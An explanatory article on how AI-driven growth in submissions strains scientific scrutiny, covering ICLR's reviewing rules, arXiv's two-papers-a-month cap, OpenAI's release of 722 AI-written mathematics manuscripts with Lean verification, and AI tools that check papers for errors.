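*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of 24,661 submissions in which average scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points. Perhaps many reviewers ignored the rules, or perhaps the permitted help made little difference. The study was not a randomised trial, because authors and reviewers had a say in which policy applied to them. Average scores are also a poor measure of scrutiny, because a reviewer who gives every paper a middling score without reading it will barely change the average.

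ICLR has asked for more evidence of human work for 2027. Reviewers who use AI to write or revise any part of a review must also submit an assessment they wrote beforehand without it and a full record of their exchange with the model, 机器之心 reports. It's hard to see who would read all this, since four reviews for each of 60,000 papers would come to 240,000. The records will probably matter only when an author complains.

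The other 2027 measures are meant to reduce the load. ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions, and allows only one from authors with no qualified reviewer among them. The first limit can't do much by itself, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 the year before. The second could do more. About 40% of the 2026 papers without a reviewer had authors who submitted several such papers, and the ones that went to full review were accepted at about half the usual rate. But a limit per author doesn't limit the number of authors, and it gives newcomers a reason to offer senior researchers credit for work they didn't do. If the figure of 60,000 is roughly right, the limits have not stopped the growth, though submissions might have been even higher without them.

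It is unknown whether any of these rules has improved reviewing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) synthesised 230 publications and institutional records and found plenty of evidence that conferences had introduced such rules, but much less about how people behaved afterwards.

### Four reviews per paper, with less reading behind them

ICLR averaged 3.9 reviews per paper, close to its target of about four. Most conferences publish this count, but it can stay the same while experts spend fewer hours reviewing.

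Reviewers had 42% more reviews to write than a year earlier. They would have had to work 42% longer to spend as much time on each review as before, and if their total hours stayed the same, each review got 30% less time. Nobody recorded the hours, but the actual change was probably somewhere in between.

AI makes it easier for reviewers to submit all their reviews without spending the hours to write them. Suppose a review by a person takes two hours, roughly what Arbuzov and colleagues assume for NeurIPS, and a fully AI-generated one takes no time. Four reviews would then involve an average of 6.3 hours of reading instead of 8. This loss can't simply be added to the loss from heavier loads, because reviewers may be using chatbots to cope with those loads.

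The loss also falls unevenly. If each of a paper's four reviews had an independent 21% chance of being AI-generated, about 61% of papers got at least one such review, and about 3% (some 600 papers) got three or four. At the detection rate from the *BMJ* trial, at least one of four independent reviewers would find a given major error 75% of the time. That drops to 65% if 21% of reviews are AI-generated and those reviews find nothing. Assuming they find nothing is too harsh, because AI-generated reviews can catch real errors. Both percentages are also rough because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

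The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a team that withdrew its ICLR 2026 submission after four reviewers recommended rejection. The team said the reviews complained of missing experiments that were in the paper. Only the team's account is available, but if it is accurate, those complaints were made without a proper reading of the paper and added to the review count without providing any scrutiny.

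Reviewers can lack expertise even when no AI is involved. 机器之心 reports that one ICLR 2027 reviewer admitted to lacking the background to judge Artur Chakhvadze's paper properly, and that Chakhvadze praised the reviewer's honesty and blamed the assignment process. Chakhvadze had seen other reviewers misunderstand the basics of a field and still rate their confidence at 3 out of 4.

All of this came to light because ICLR publishes its reviews. At most journals, only the editors, the authors and sometimes the other reviewers see them. Reviewers at such a journal could read less and less while every manuscript still got two or three reviews, and outsiders couldn't tell.

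## arXiv's limit of two submissions a month

Machine-learning researchers usually post their papers on arXiv too, often before a conference has reviewed them. arXiv, the largest preprint server, opened in 1991 and covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It has no peer reviewers, so a paper can go online within days. People still look at each submission first, though, and by the autumn of 2026 they could not keep up.

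### What the moderators check

About 300 volunteers moderate arXiv, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). They are subject experts who decide whether a submission belongs on the site and in which category. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, work should be topical and "refereeable", meaning that a reviewer could sensibly examine it. Moderators can reject plagiarism, course projects and papers with nothing new in them. They don't rerun analyses, check proofs or send authors comments.

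arXiv's moderators screen papers much as a journal editor does in a desk decision, and they rarely check the work itself. They would have had little reason to stop the Potsdam climate paper, which was on topic and properly written.

If arXiv's moderators had split the September 2026 submissions equally, each would have had about 135. At five minutes per submission, that would be 11 hours of unpaid work in a month, and moderators in the fastest-growing categories presumably had far more.

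### Forty thousand submissions in a month

The table's figure for November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, comes from Cutts. The others come from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of the limit (Boboris, 2026).

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| November 2022 | 17,271 | 9.5% |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
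| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

Single months are noisy, but growth hardly changed in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and most of the later surge is very recent. arXiv submissions grew by only 14% in 2025. If September 2025 was also 14% above September 2024, submissions rose by roughly 70% over the next year, about twice the 33% growth that Dahl reported for journals in early 2026.

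The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about two for every nine papers. arXiv's submission totals probably understate the moderators' work, because they seem to leave out papers that moderators rejected. In March 2026, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page gave a running total of 2,980,812. Adding the 2,431 articles that arXiv had taken over from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on the site.

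Submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence category rose more than sixfold in two years, while the overall total doubled, so the other categories together less than doubled. The economics blogger paulgp argues in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* that there is no general surge. By that analysis, machine-learning papers grew 18% a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, though the second period may end too early to include much of the recent growth. Authors may also now file under artificial intelligence what they used to file under machine learning, which would exaggerate the sixfold rise but can't explain the doubling of the total.

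### Three narrower rules

arXiv first restricted the types of paper that were easiest to mass-produce. In October 2025 it stopped taking survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Position papers are the academic version of an opinion piece. Many of the surveys were little more than annotated bibliographies, The Decoder reported, and arXiv wanted its moderators to spend their time on new research. In effect, it handed the screening of these papers to reviewers elsewhere, who were already short of time.

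Until January 2026, a first-time submitter to arXiv needed only an email address from a reputable research institution. Since 21 January, an established arXiv author in the same field has had to endorse the newcomer (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions. Endorsement makes it harder to open many accounts, but an endorser vouches for a person and needn't have read the paper closely.

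In May arXiv threatened authors with a one-year ban if they submitted AI output that they had plainly not checked. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web pointed out that this catches only the most careless people. ICML's hidden instructions to AI reviewers had the same weakness. An author who deletes the leftover note and looks up the references avoids the ban, even if the paper's result is wrong.

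All three rules require somebody to judge a paper or a person, and submissions kept growing.

### How arXiv counts to two

The cap of 1 October 2026 limits each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at any time, in all categories combined. Moderators could already restrict people who submitted far too much, but only by judging each case, which the cap does not require.

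arXiv wanted to limit the use of moderators' time, and the details follow from that. A rejected paper uses up one of the two places, because a moderator had to look at it. A paper that its author withdraws before it appears does not. If moderators hold a paper into the following month, it doesn't use up one of that month's places.

The cap doesn't cover revisions, which also take up time. In March 2026 the physicist Fowlie (2026) described a sudden rise in revised versions across all categories, which an AI-generated analysis of arXiv's data had confirmed. Nobody has established the cause. After a paper's fifth version, a separate rule limits authors to one revision a week.

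arXiv counts each paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. An astrophysics blogger, telescoper (2026), noticed on the second day that large collaborations could get around the limit by taking turns. Five colleagues who write everything together can submit ten papers a month, or 120 a year. This is within the rules, since arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, according to the open-science advocate Avasthi (2026).

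arXiv could close the gap by counting every author, as ICLR does with its limit of 20. But then a student could lose the chance to post a first paper because the supervisor had already used up the month's allowance. This problem is serious enough at conferences that Cao (2025), in *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections*, proposes a system for choosing which papers to reject under such limits, and finds it fairer than the rules of CVPR 2025, a large computer-vision conference.

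### Why October still set a record

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays.

Without the cap, October's total might have been even higher. October tends to be a busy month, and arXiv has announced October records before. ICLR's 25 September deadline also probably led many machine-learning researchers to post papers on arXiv in the weeks around it.

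But the cap clearly didn't reduce submissions by much, and there are three likely reasons.

The first is that too few people were above the limit. Suppose that 300 people had each sent ten papers in September. Holding them to two would have removed 2,400 papers, or 6% of the total, and a rise in submissions in October could easily have offset that. Getting back to the level of September 2024 would have meant removing nearly 20,000. For the cap to remove that many, the people above the limit would have had to account for about 60% of all submissions if they each sent ten papers a month, or practically all of them if they each sent four. The moderators' earlier restrictions had presumably already dealt with some of the most extreme cases, which left less for the cap to remove.

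Another possibility is that prolific groups divided the submitting among their members. If so, the number of different submitters should have jumped in October, while the number of papers listing any given author stayed about the same. arXiv shows the submitter's name on each paper's page, so outsiders could test this.

The growth may instead come from people who submit far fewer than two papers a month, either because there are more of them or because each writes a little more. Boboris reports that submissions per author are rising sharply at open-access archives generally, but that average could rise because a few people write far more or because everybody writes slightly more.

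The first and third explanations are compatible and together probably account for most of the result. Two papers a month is 24 a year, which few researchers manage even with AI. Rotating submitters takes some organising, and large collaborations and paper mills are best placed to do it. We won't know how much they contributed until someone counts the submitters' names.

### The case for the cap

A cap can be worthwhile even if it barely changes the total number of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks. If a weak paper takes four times as long to handle as a sound one, removing 6% of submissions, all of them weak, would save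 far more than 6% of the work. The number of support tickets and the length of the queue would therefore show the cap's effect better than the monthly total, but arXiv hasn't published either for October.

The cap is also easy to enforce because software can count submissions. A ban is harder because it requires evidence that an author didn't read their own paper, which takes time to collect, and the author may appeal.

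The limit may also change what people submit. arXiv says that moderators are seeing more thin papers on narrow questions and more salami papers, in which authors split one study into several articles. An author limited to two submissions a month has a reason to combine those articles and leave out the weakest work. Cutts argues more broadly for slowing down, on the grounds that people write more carefully when they can't submit something every day, and that publishing fewer papers doesn't mean making less progress.

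Cutts notes that several journals and conferences now also limit submissions, and that the Center for Open Science stopped accepting papers on its general preprint server in August 2025.

### The objections

Times Higher Education reports that prolific authors say there are explanations for their output. That is plausible, because a long list of papers can come from a large team or from years of work that finishes all at once. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone worked.

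Avasthi makes the most detailed case against the cap, arguing that if a small share of authors causes the problem, arXiv should restrict only those authors. Instead, the cap applies to everyone, including people in categories that grew slowly. Among those Avasthi considers unfairly restricted are a lab with three papers to post after two years of work, a student with several thesis chapters, and anyone facing a conference deadline. Avasthi adds that authors may hold back unusual work that a moderator might not like, because a rejected submission counts toward the limit.

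The lab is the weakest of these examples, because a second member can submit the third paper or the lab can wait until the next month. The student has a better complaint, because someone who works alone has nobody else to submit papers, and six chapters would take three months to post. So the cap restricts solitary authors most and big groups least, even though it is meant to stop mass production.

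Avasthi also defends small papers. A failed experiment or a single figure with its data can help another lab long before a finished article would, and preprint servers exist partly so that authors can decide when to share. This is a fair point about research, but moderators have more work when the same content arrives as forty small papers instead of ten large ones.

The most useful part of the critique is Avasthi's proposal to let submissions through quickly if they come with their raw data, code and a record of how the authors used AI, and to hold back those that readers would have to take entirely on trust. This might be hard to enforce, since authors could attach files that nobody opens. But it would make later checks easier, which a limit on numbers does not. Nobody can reanalyse a result without the data, and the SCORE programme could find data for only a minority of papers. Avasthi's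 rule would also rely on software to examine the files. ScienceAlert reported a similar view during the argument over the May bans, that the answer to AI-generated papers may involve more AI.

Finally, Avasthi objects that arXiv has set no conditions for lifting the cap. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

### What a quota can do for scrutiny

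How much a quota helps depends on who is writing the extra papers. In an invented example, 20,000 people each submit one paper a month, and moderators have 1,000 hours a month to check them, or three minutes per paper. Then submissions double, and the server limits each person to two a month.

| Who sends the extra 20,000 papers | Submissions under the limit | Minutes per submission |
|---|---|---|
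| 2,000 of the submitters, ten more each | 22,000 | 2.7 |
| The same 2,000, but co-authors submit for them | 40,000 | 1.5 |
| All 20,000 submitters, one more each | 40,000 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 newcomers, one each | 40,000 | 1.5 |

The quota works well in the first row and has no effect in the others. October's total seems to fit the lower rows better, but it isn't enough to tell which of them applies.

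AI probably causes much of the growth in the third row. With the 36% increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found on arXiv, someone who used to post two papers a year would post 2.7, about a ninth of what the cap allows. To stop that increase, arXiv would have to set the limit at two papers a year, which would turn away ordinary researchers. A submission fee, unlike the current cap, would affect these authors, but it would have the same drawbacks as fees at journals.

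The present limit also allows submissions to grow a great deal. If 240,000 people each posted two papers a year, arXiv would receive 40,000 a month, close to the current total. If they each posted two a month, the most the limit allows, it would receive 480,000 a month.

Even if a quota reduces submissions, it first saves work for moderators, who mostly do things other than check papers. Reviewers and readers gain only if the extra papers are never written. If an author takes the third paper to another server or straight to a journal, the same experts have just as many papers to read. If the author merges three thin papers into one, scrutiny per paper rises, but the number of findings stays the same. Readers save a little time because they don't have to go through the same introduction and methods three times. The gain is largest when authors drop work they think is weak.

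To handle growth spread across many authors, arXiv needs either more moderating time or less work per paper. It could get some of that time by recruiting newcomers as moderators once they have experience, much as conferences require authors to review. The better tools arXiv is working on could reduce the work. Either change would shorten the queue and get papers to readers sooner, but the findings would still be unchecked.

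## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematics manuscripts online. Under arXiv's limit of two papers a month, one person would need thirty years to submit that many. OpenAI used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the papers reached readers without being checked by a moderator, editor or referee.

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the manuscripts. The company gave it about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*. The manuscripts report results on 372 of the problems, about 9%, and many of these have more than one paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took as much computing as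 about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Some of the problems are famous. One 199-page paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin, narrowing region along each edge. The model proved there are none in the outer eighth on either side. Another paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer-science and combinatorics results, includes a faster way to multiply matrices.

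### Three hours to write, and how long to referee

A referee for a mathematics journal has to follow the argument step by step and often fill in steps that the author left out. Aczel and colleagues use an average of six hours per review across all fields, and a mathematics review probably takes at least that long. A referee who spent six hours on the zeta paper would have less than two minutes per page.

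The table gives the time two referees would need to read each of the 722 manuscripts. The second and third rows use assumed times of 30 and 100 hours, and a full-time year is 1,700 hours.

| Hours per referee per paper | Total hours | Years of full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8,700 | 5 |
| 30 | 43,300 | 25 |
| 100 | 144,400 | 85 |

By comparison, 372 results at three hours each come to about 1,100 hours of model time. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, more than the referees need in the table's first row. But a company can run many attempts at once by adding machines. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

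If 1,500 mathematicians shared the work equally, even the total in the last row would come to less than 100 hours each. But the work can't be shared equally, because only a few specialists can referee a paper on, say, the arithmetic of elliptic curves. Several of the manuscripts may need the same few people, who also get review requests from journals.

Even careful refereeing can leave a long proof in doubt. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, which Helfgott believed he had fixed, and the proof eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A computer verified a formal version in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

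The manuscripts also lack the check that authors normally do before sharing a mathematics paper. Authors are supposed to understand their argument, verify it and take responsibility for it, and they can explain it when a referee gets stuck. A model that outsiders can't use wrote these manuscripts, and OpenAI warns in its repository notes that they are at different stages of verification.

The writing makes this worse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe the release as astonishing and important mathematics but find most of the write-ups impenetrable. A clearer version that saved two referees five hours each would save ten hours in total, more than the model spent on the average result.

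### One sign error and three withdrawn papers

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October the company had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

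The withdrawals came within a day, while *Nature* took about twenty months to retract the Potsdam climate paper. This is partly because there is little to dispute once someone points out a wrong sign, and the author can either repair the argument or not. The Potsdam researchers and their critics had to settle how much one country's data mattered.

The 17 withdrawn or repaired papers are 2.4% of the release, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because it includes only errors found in the first four days, when few people can have read many of the papers.

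The withdrawals also show how errors spread when papers depend on each other. The proof about equations with solutions in fractions uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only 86%. Checking a result also helps every paper that uses it. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, so confirming it is worth more than confirming a paper that nothing else depends on.

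### What a machine-checked proof settles

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof breaks an argument into very small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, the next step doesn't follow and the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel therefore catches close to 100% of broken steps, a far higher share than reviewers caught in the *BMJ* trial.

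The kernel checks only what the code states. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out other questions to ask about AI-generated code before relying on it. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, runs the blog.

**Does the formal statement match the paper?** Xena uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ with $n$ at least 3. A careless programmer might write in Lean that no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy it. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

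That mistake would show up when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, then any claim about all such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, an error at this stage causes no visible failure. The resulting theorem is true but differs from the conjecture in the title.

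A person therefore has to read the statement, along with any definitions that experts haven't already checked. How long this takes varies widely. The statement of the zeta result is nine lines long and uses the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The essential definitions took about 5,600 lines when the startup Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. In November Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, presumably because most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false.

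Lean checks a proof when its code is compiled, so someone other than the author should compile it. This is usually easy, but not always. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Buzzard declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

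**Does the proof assume anything it shouldn't?** Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so an unfinished file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also add an axiom that amounts to the desired conclusion, or make Lean accept the output of a compiled program that the kernel hasn't checked. noze looked for all of these in the earlier OpenAI proofs. The main files contained none of them and used only three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics routinely relies on.

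A tool called Comparator automates this test. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user supplies a challenge file that states the theorem, a solution file and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator checks that the solution proves that theorem using only those axioms. A person can then check the challenge file and its definitions and ignore the proof.

Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof, and it may have others. Comparator can check a proof with a second kernel, written by other programmers, as well as Lean's own. Both kernels would then have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

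A theorem that passes these tests is proved, even if no one can follow the written version. Avigad and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

A Lean proof doesn't automatically make the written argument equally certain. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the October papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. A mathematician who borrows an intermediate step from one of these papers may be using something that Lean never checked, even though the main theorem is true.

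### How many main theorems the Lean code covers

Xena reports that for around 38 of "the 290 OpenAI theorems which come with Lean code", the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were finished. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician commenting on Xena's post, believes that the Lean code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis doesn't state the main theorem either.

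It isn't clear what the 290 counts, and other published figures differ.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Xena | Papers with some Lean code | about 45% of 722, or 325 |
| OpenAI | Main results with a formal proof | 300 from 719 manuscripts, or 42% |
| Quanta Magazine | Results with a formal proof | about a third |
| Xena | "Theorems" with Lean code | 290 |

(OpenAI's figure comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. The 719 leaves out the three withdrawn papers.)

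If the 290 are manuscripts, they make up 40% of the release, which doesn't match Xena's own figure of 45%. They may instead be problems, each with one or more papers, in which case 78% of the 372 problems have some Lean code.

Whether the 290 are manuscripts or problems makes little difference. If they are manuscripts, Lean code states the main theorem of 252. If they are problems, and the code does not state the main theorem for the same 13% of the 325 papers with code, the number is about 280. Either way, some 440 to 470 manuscripts had no formal version of their main theorem and needed a human reader. That range should fall, because OpenAI has promised to add more Lean code as it becomes available.

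Lean can save a lot of refereeing. Suppose confirming a formal statement takes two hours and an ordinary report takes each of two referees 30 hours. With 280 statements to confirm and 442 papers to referee, the total falls from about 43,300 hours to 27,100, nearly all of it spent on papers without adequate Lean code.

But in mid-November people still hadn't run the tests systematically on many of the papers. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures and stressed that anyone could run the tests.

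### What the advisory group asked for

Before the release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid and have no say in the company's decisions.

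The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its advice on 29 September, a week before the release, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the advice is for laboratories that do so anyway.

If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, AGMAI wants the result shared in the usual way, through a preprint, a journal and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, AGMAI asks the laboratory to do more of the work before release. The table compares AGMAI's main requests with what OpenAI did.

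| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Citations, often incomplete |
| Write each proof in the style of an ordinary paper | Papers that many experts found hard to read |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Its own GitHub repository, while it explores alternatives |
| Publish the prompt and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both for ten results |
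| Give the time and cost of each result | An average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean code for about 45% of papers |
| Report how many similar problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted |
| Pay for the work of understanding the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The request about failures matters because each attempt is another chance for a model to produce a convincing wrong proof, which affects how far to trust an unverified one. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300 correctly, and writes a convincing wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,700. About 11% of its apparent solutions are then wrong. This calculation requires the number of attempts, although that number alone doesn't reveal the actual rate of convincing wrong proofs.

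AGMAI also wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide how to spend any money for understanding the results. If a laboratory chose which of its own results to fund work on, mathematicians might end up studying the ones that made the best publicity.

Capucci (2026), a researcher who approved of the advice, agreed that laboratories would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. Access would also help with checking, because a referee who could question the model might resolve in minutes a step that would otherwise take a day. The model's explanation could be wrong, however.

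### How mathematicians have responded

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments in the first days. Tim Santens had thought of a result like the one on the zeta function as complete science fiction. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer is well suited to check those two papers, since someone who invented or developed a technique can probably tell quickly whether an argument uses it properly.

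Constantin reports that AGMAI's members called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Surprise and admiration don't count as checks, and most early comments came from people who could hardly have had time to read a long proof.

On 24 October, four mathematicians announced the first organised effort to read the papers, a volunteer project to rewrite them more clearly and fill in missing citations. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited everyone from students to professors to take part and asked for reviewers in each subject. Rewriting a proof carefully is a good way to check it, because the writer has to understand why each step works. But someone who only polishes the wording, or has a chatbot do it, could leave a wrong step in place and make it look more trustworthy.

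The project depends on people choosing to spend time on it. A mathematician who works through an AI-written proof doesn't get a theorem to publish, and may be confirming that a machine has solved the problem they were working on. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October wanted to change these incentives. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities recognise more kinds of scholarly work and that mathematicians get credit for joining large shared projects. It also says that its proposals may temporarily increase the burden on faculty, who are the people best placed to check the papers.

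There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many manuscripts anyone has read in full. The figures for withdrawals and repairs date from 10 October, so they omit anything found later. It is equally hard to measure how much the manuscripts have been used. The zeta result is the best-documented case. Someone else had already put it through Lean independently, and it had led to a follow-up paper. But it is among the most famous results in the release, and its formal statement is one of the easiest to read, so it is weak evidence of how much attention the others have received.

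### Why mathematics is the favourable case

In most fields a reviewer depends on raw data, code and laboratory conditions that are outside the paper. A mathematical proof can contain everything needed to check it. If the Potsdam researchers had written their whole calculation in Lean, its kernel could have confirmed that the projected losses followed from the data. It would also have accepted the wrong figures for Uzbekistan, because logic alone can't establish what a country's economy produced in 1995.

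Mathematicians also agree unusually well about what counts as an error. When Lean rejects a proof, the author knows which step failed, and although the theorem may be true, that proof doesn't establish it. After a failed replication, by contrast, researchers may still disagree about whether the original finding was wrong.

AI is also making this kind of checking faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's system took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and could do it in 30 hours by November. The same methods can find mistakes in mathematics that people wrote. If formalizing a proof comes to take as little work as producing one, laboratories could publish every theorem with its Lean proof, and a tenfold increase in theorems would require hardly any more expert time to check the proofs themselves.

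Experts would still have to read the statements, and that work grows with the number of theorems. Mathlib reduces it because once people have checked a definition, every later theorem can use it. Avigad and colleagues worry that formalizing everything in a hurry would produce code that nobody can reuse. They recall a project on packing spheres in eight dimensions, whose members found it easier to rewrite AI-generated code from scratch than to clean it up. Such code can still prove that a theorem is true, but it adds few trusted definitions, so people have to repeat more of the reading for the next theorem.

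## AI systems that check papers in bulk

Few findings outside mathematics can come with a machine-checked proof, but an AI system can now read almost any paper and look for errors at very low cost. This is the best reason to expect scrutiny to rise. If AI lowers the cost of checking papers as fast as it lowers the cost of writing them, checking can keep up with the growing number of papers.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors different AI models found in economics papers. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found about 30%. In July 2026, one model found 99% when each paper contained a single planted error. Over the past year, the lowest price of finding half of the errors with a model fell about 90-fold. The two economists needed such a tool because their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers in four months, far more than they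 could afford to have people review.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because the models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained more than one, as papers often do. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an *Economist* article reporting that when the two economists ran an AI verifier on their own 1,000 papers, it flagged at least one error in every paper and a severe one in 842. Also, whoever plants the errors decides what counts as an error, so a better test is to look for mistakes that authors made themselves.

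### Counterexamples in arXiv mathematics papers

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes such a test in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the main theorems of arXiv papers and search for counterexamples, specific cases where a theorem fails. The table gives the results, with the numbers of papers calculated from the percentages.

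| Result | 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (35.67%) | 83 (60.58%) |
| A gap in the literal wording, though the intent is clear | 183 (27.9%) | 30 (21.9%) |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 200 (30.49%) | 22 (16.06%) |
| Major error, so a central claim needs reworking | 39 (5.95%) | 2 (1.46%) |

Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was verified and rated for severity, but not whether people or a model did this, or how the team chose the papers. If the later papers came from different branches of mathematics, that alone could change the error rate. Counterexamples are at least easy to confirm, often by working through one case. The search misses flawed proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexample. If the counterexamples are sound, the true share of papers with major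 errors is therefore probably higher than 6%.

Only two of the later papers had major errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the later rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%. The drop is probably real but could be much smaller than it looks. The share of papers with a minor or major error fell from 36% to 18%, which is stronger evidence of a change.

Gehrunger thinks that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, as many colleagues have said they do. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged some use of AI. If only those papers had been checked, and every major error in them fixed, the rate would have fallen from 5.95% to about 4.5%. To halve the combined rate, about half of all authors would have had to check and fix their papers this way. It is possible that this many did, since someone who only asked a model to look for mistakes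 might not mention it.

Gehrunger's other explanation is less encouraging: more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to detect. In that case, the model would be missing errors in the recent papers. Mathematicians could test this by refereeing a sample of the papers in which the model found no errors.

If authors' own checks explain most of the fall, scrutiny has risen in a way that can't be seen in journals' statistics, because an author who checks a draft with a model doesn't add to the number of reviews.

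### What 45 scientists thought of AI criticisms

In most fields a criticism is harder to confirm than a counterexample, and someone who knows the subject has to judge it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to judge criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some written by the journals' own reviewers and some by three AI systems. They rated whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with evidence.

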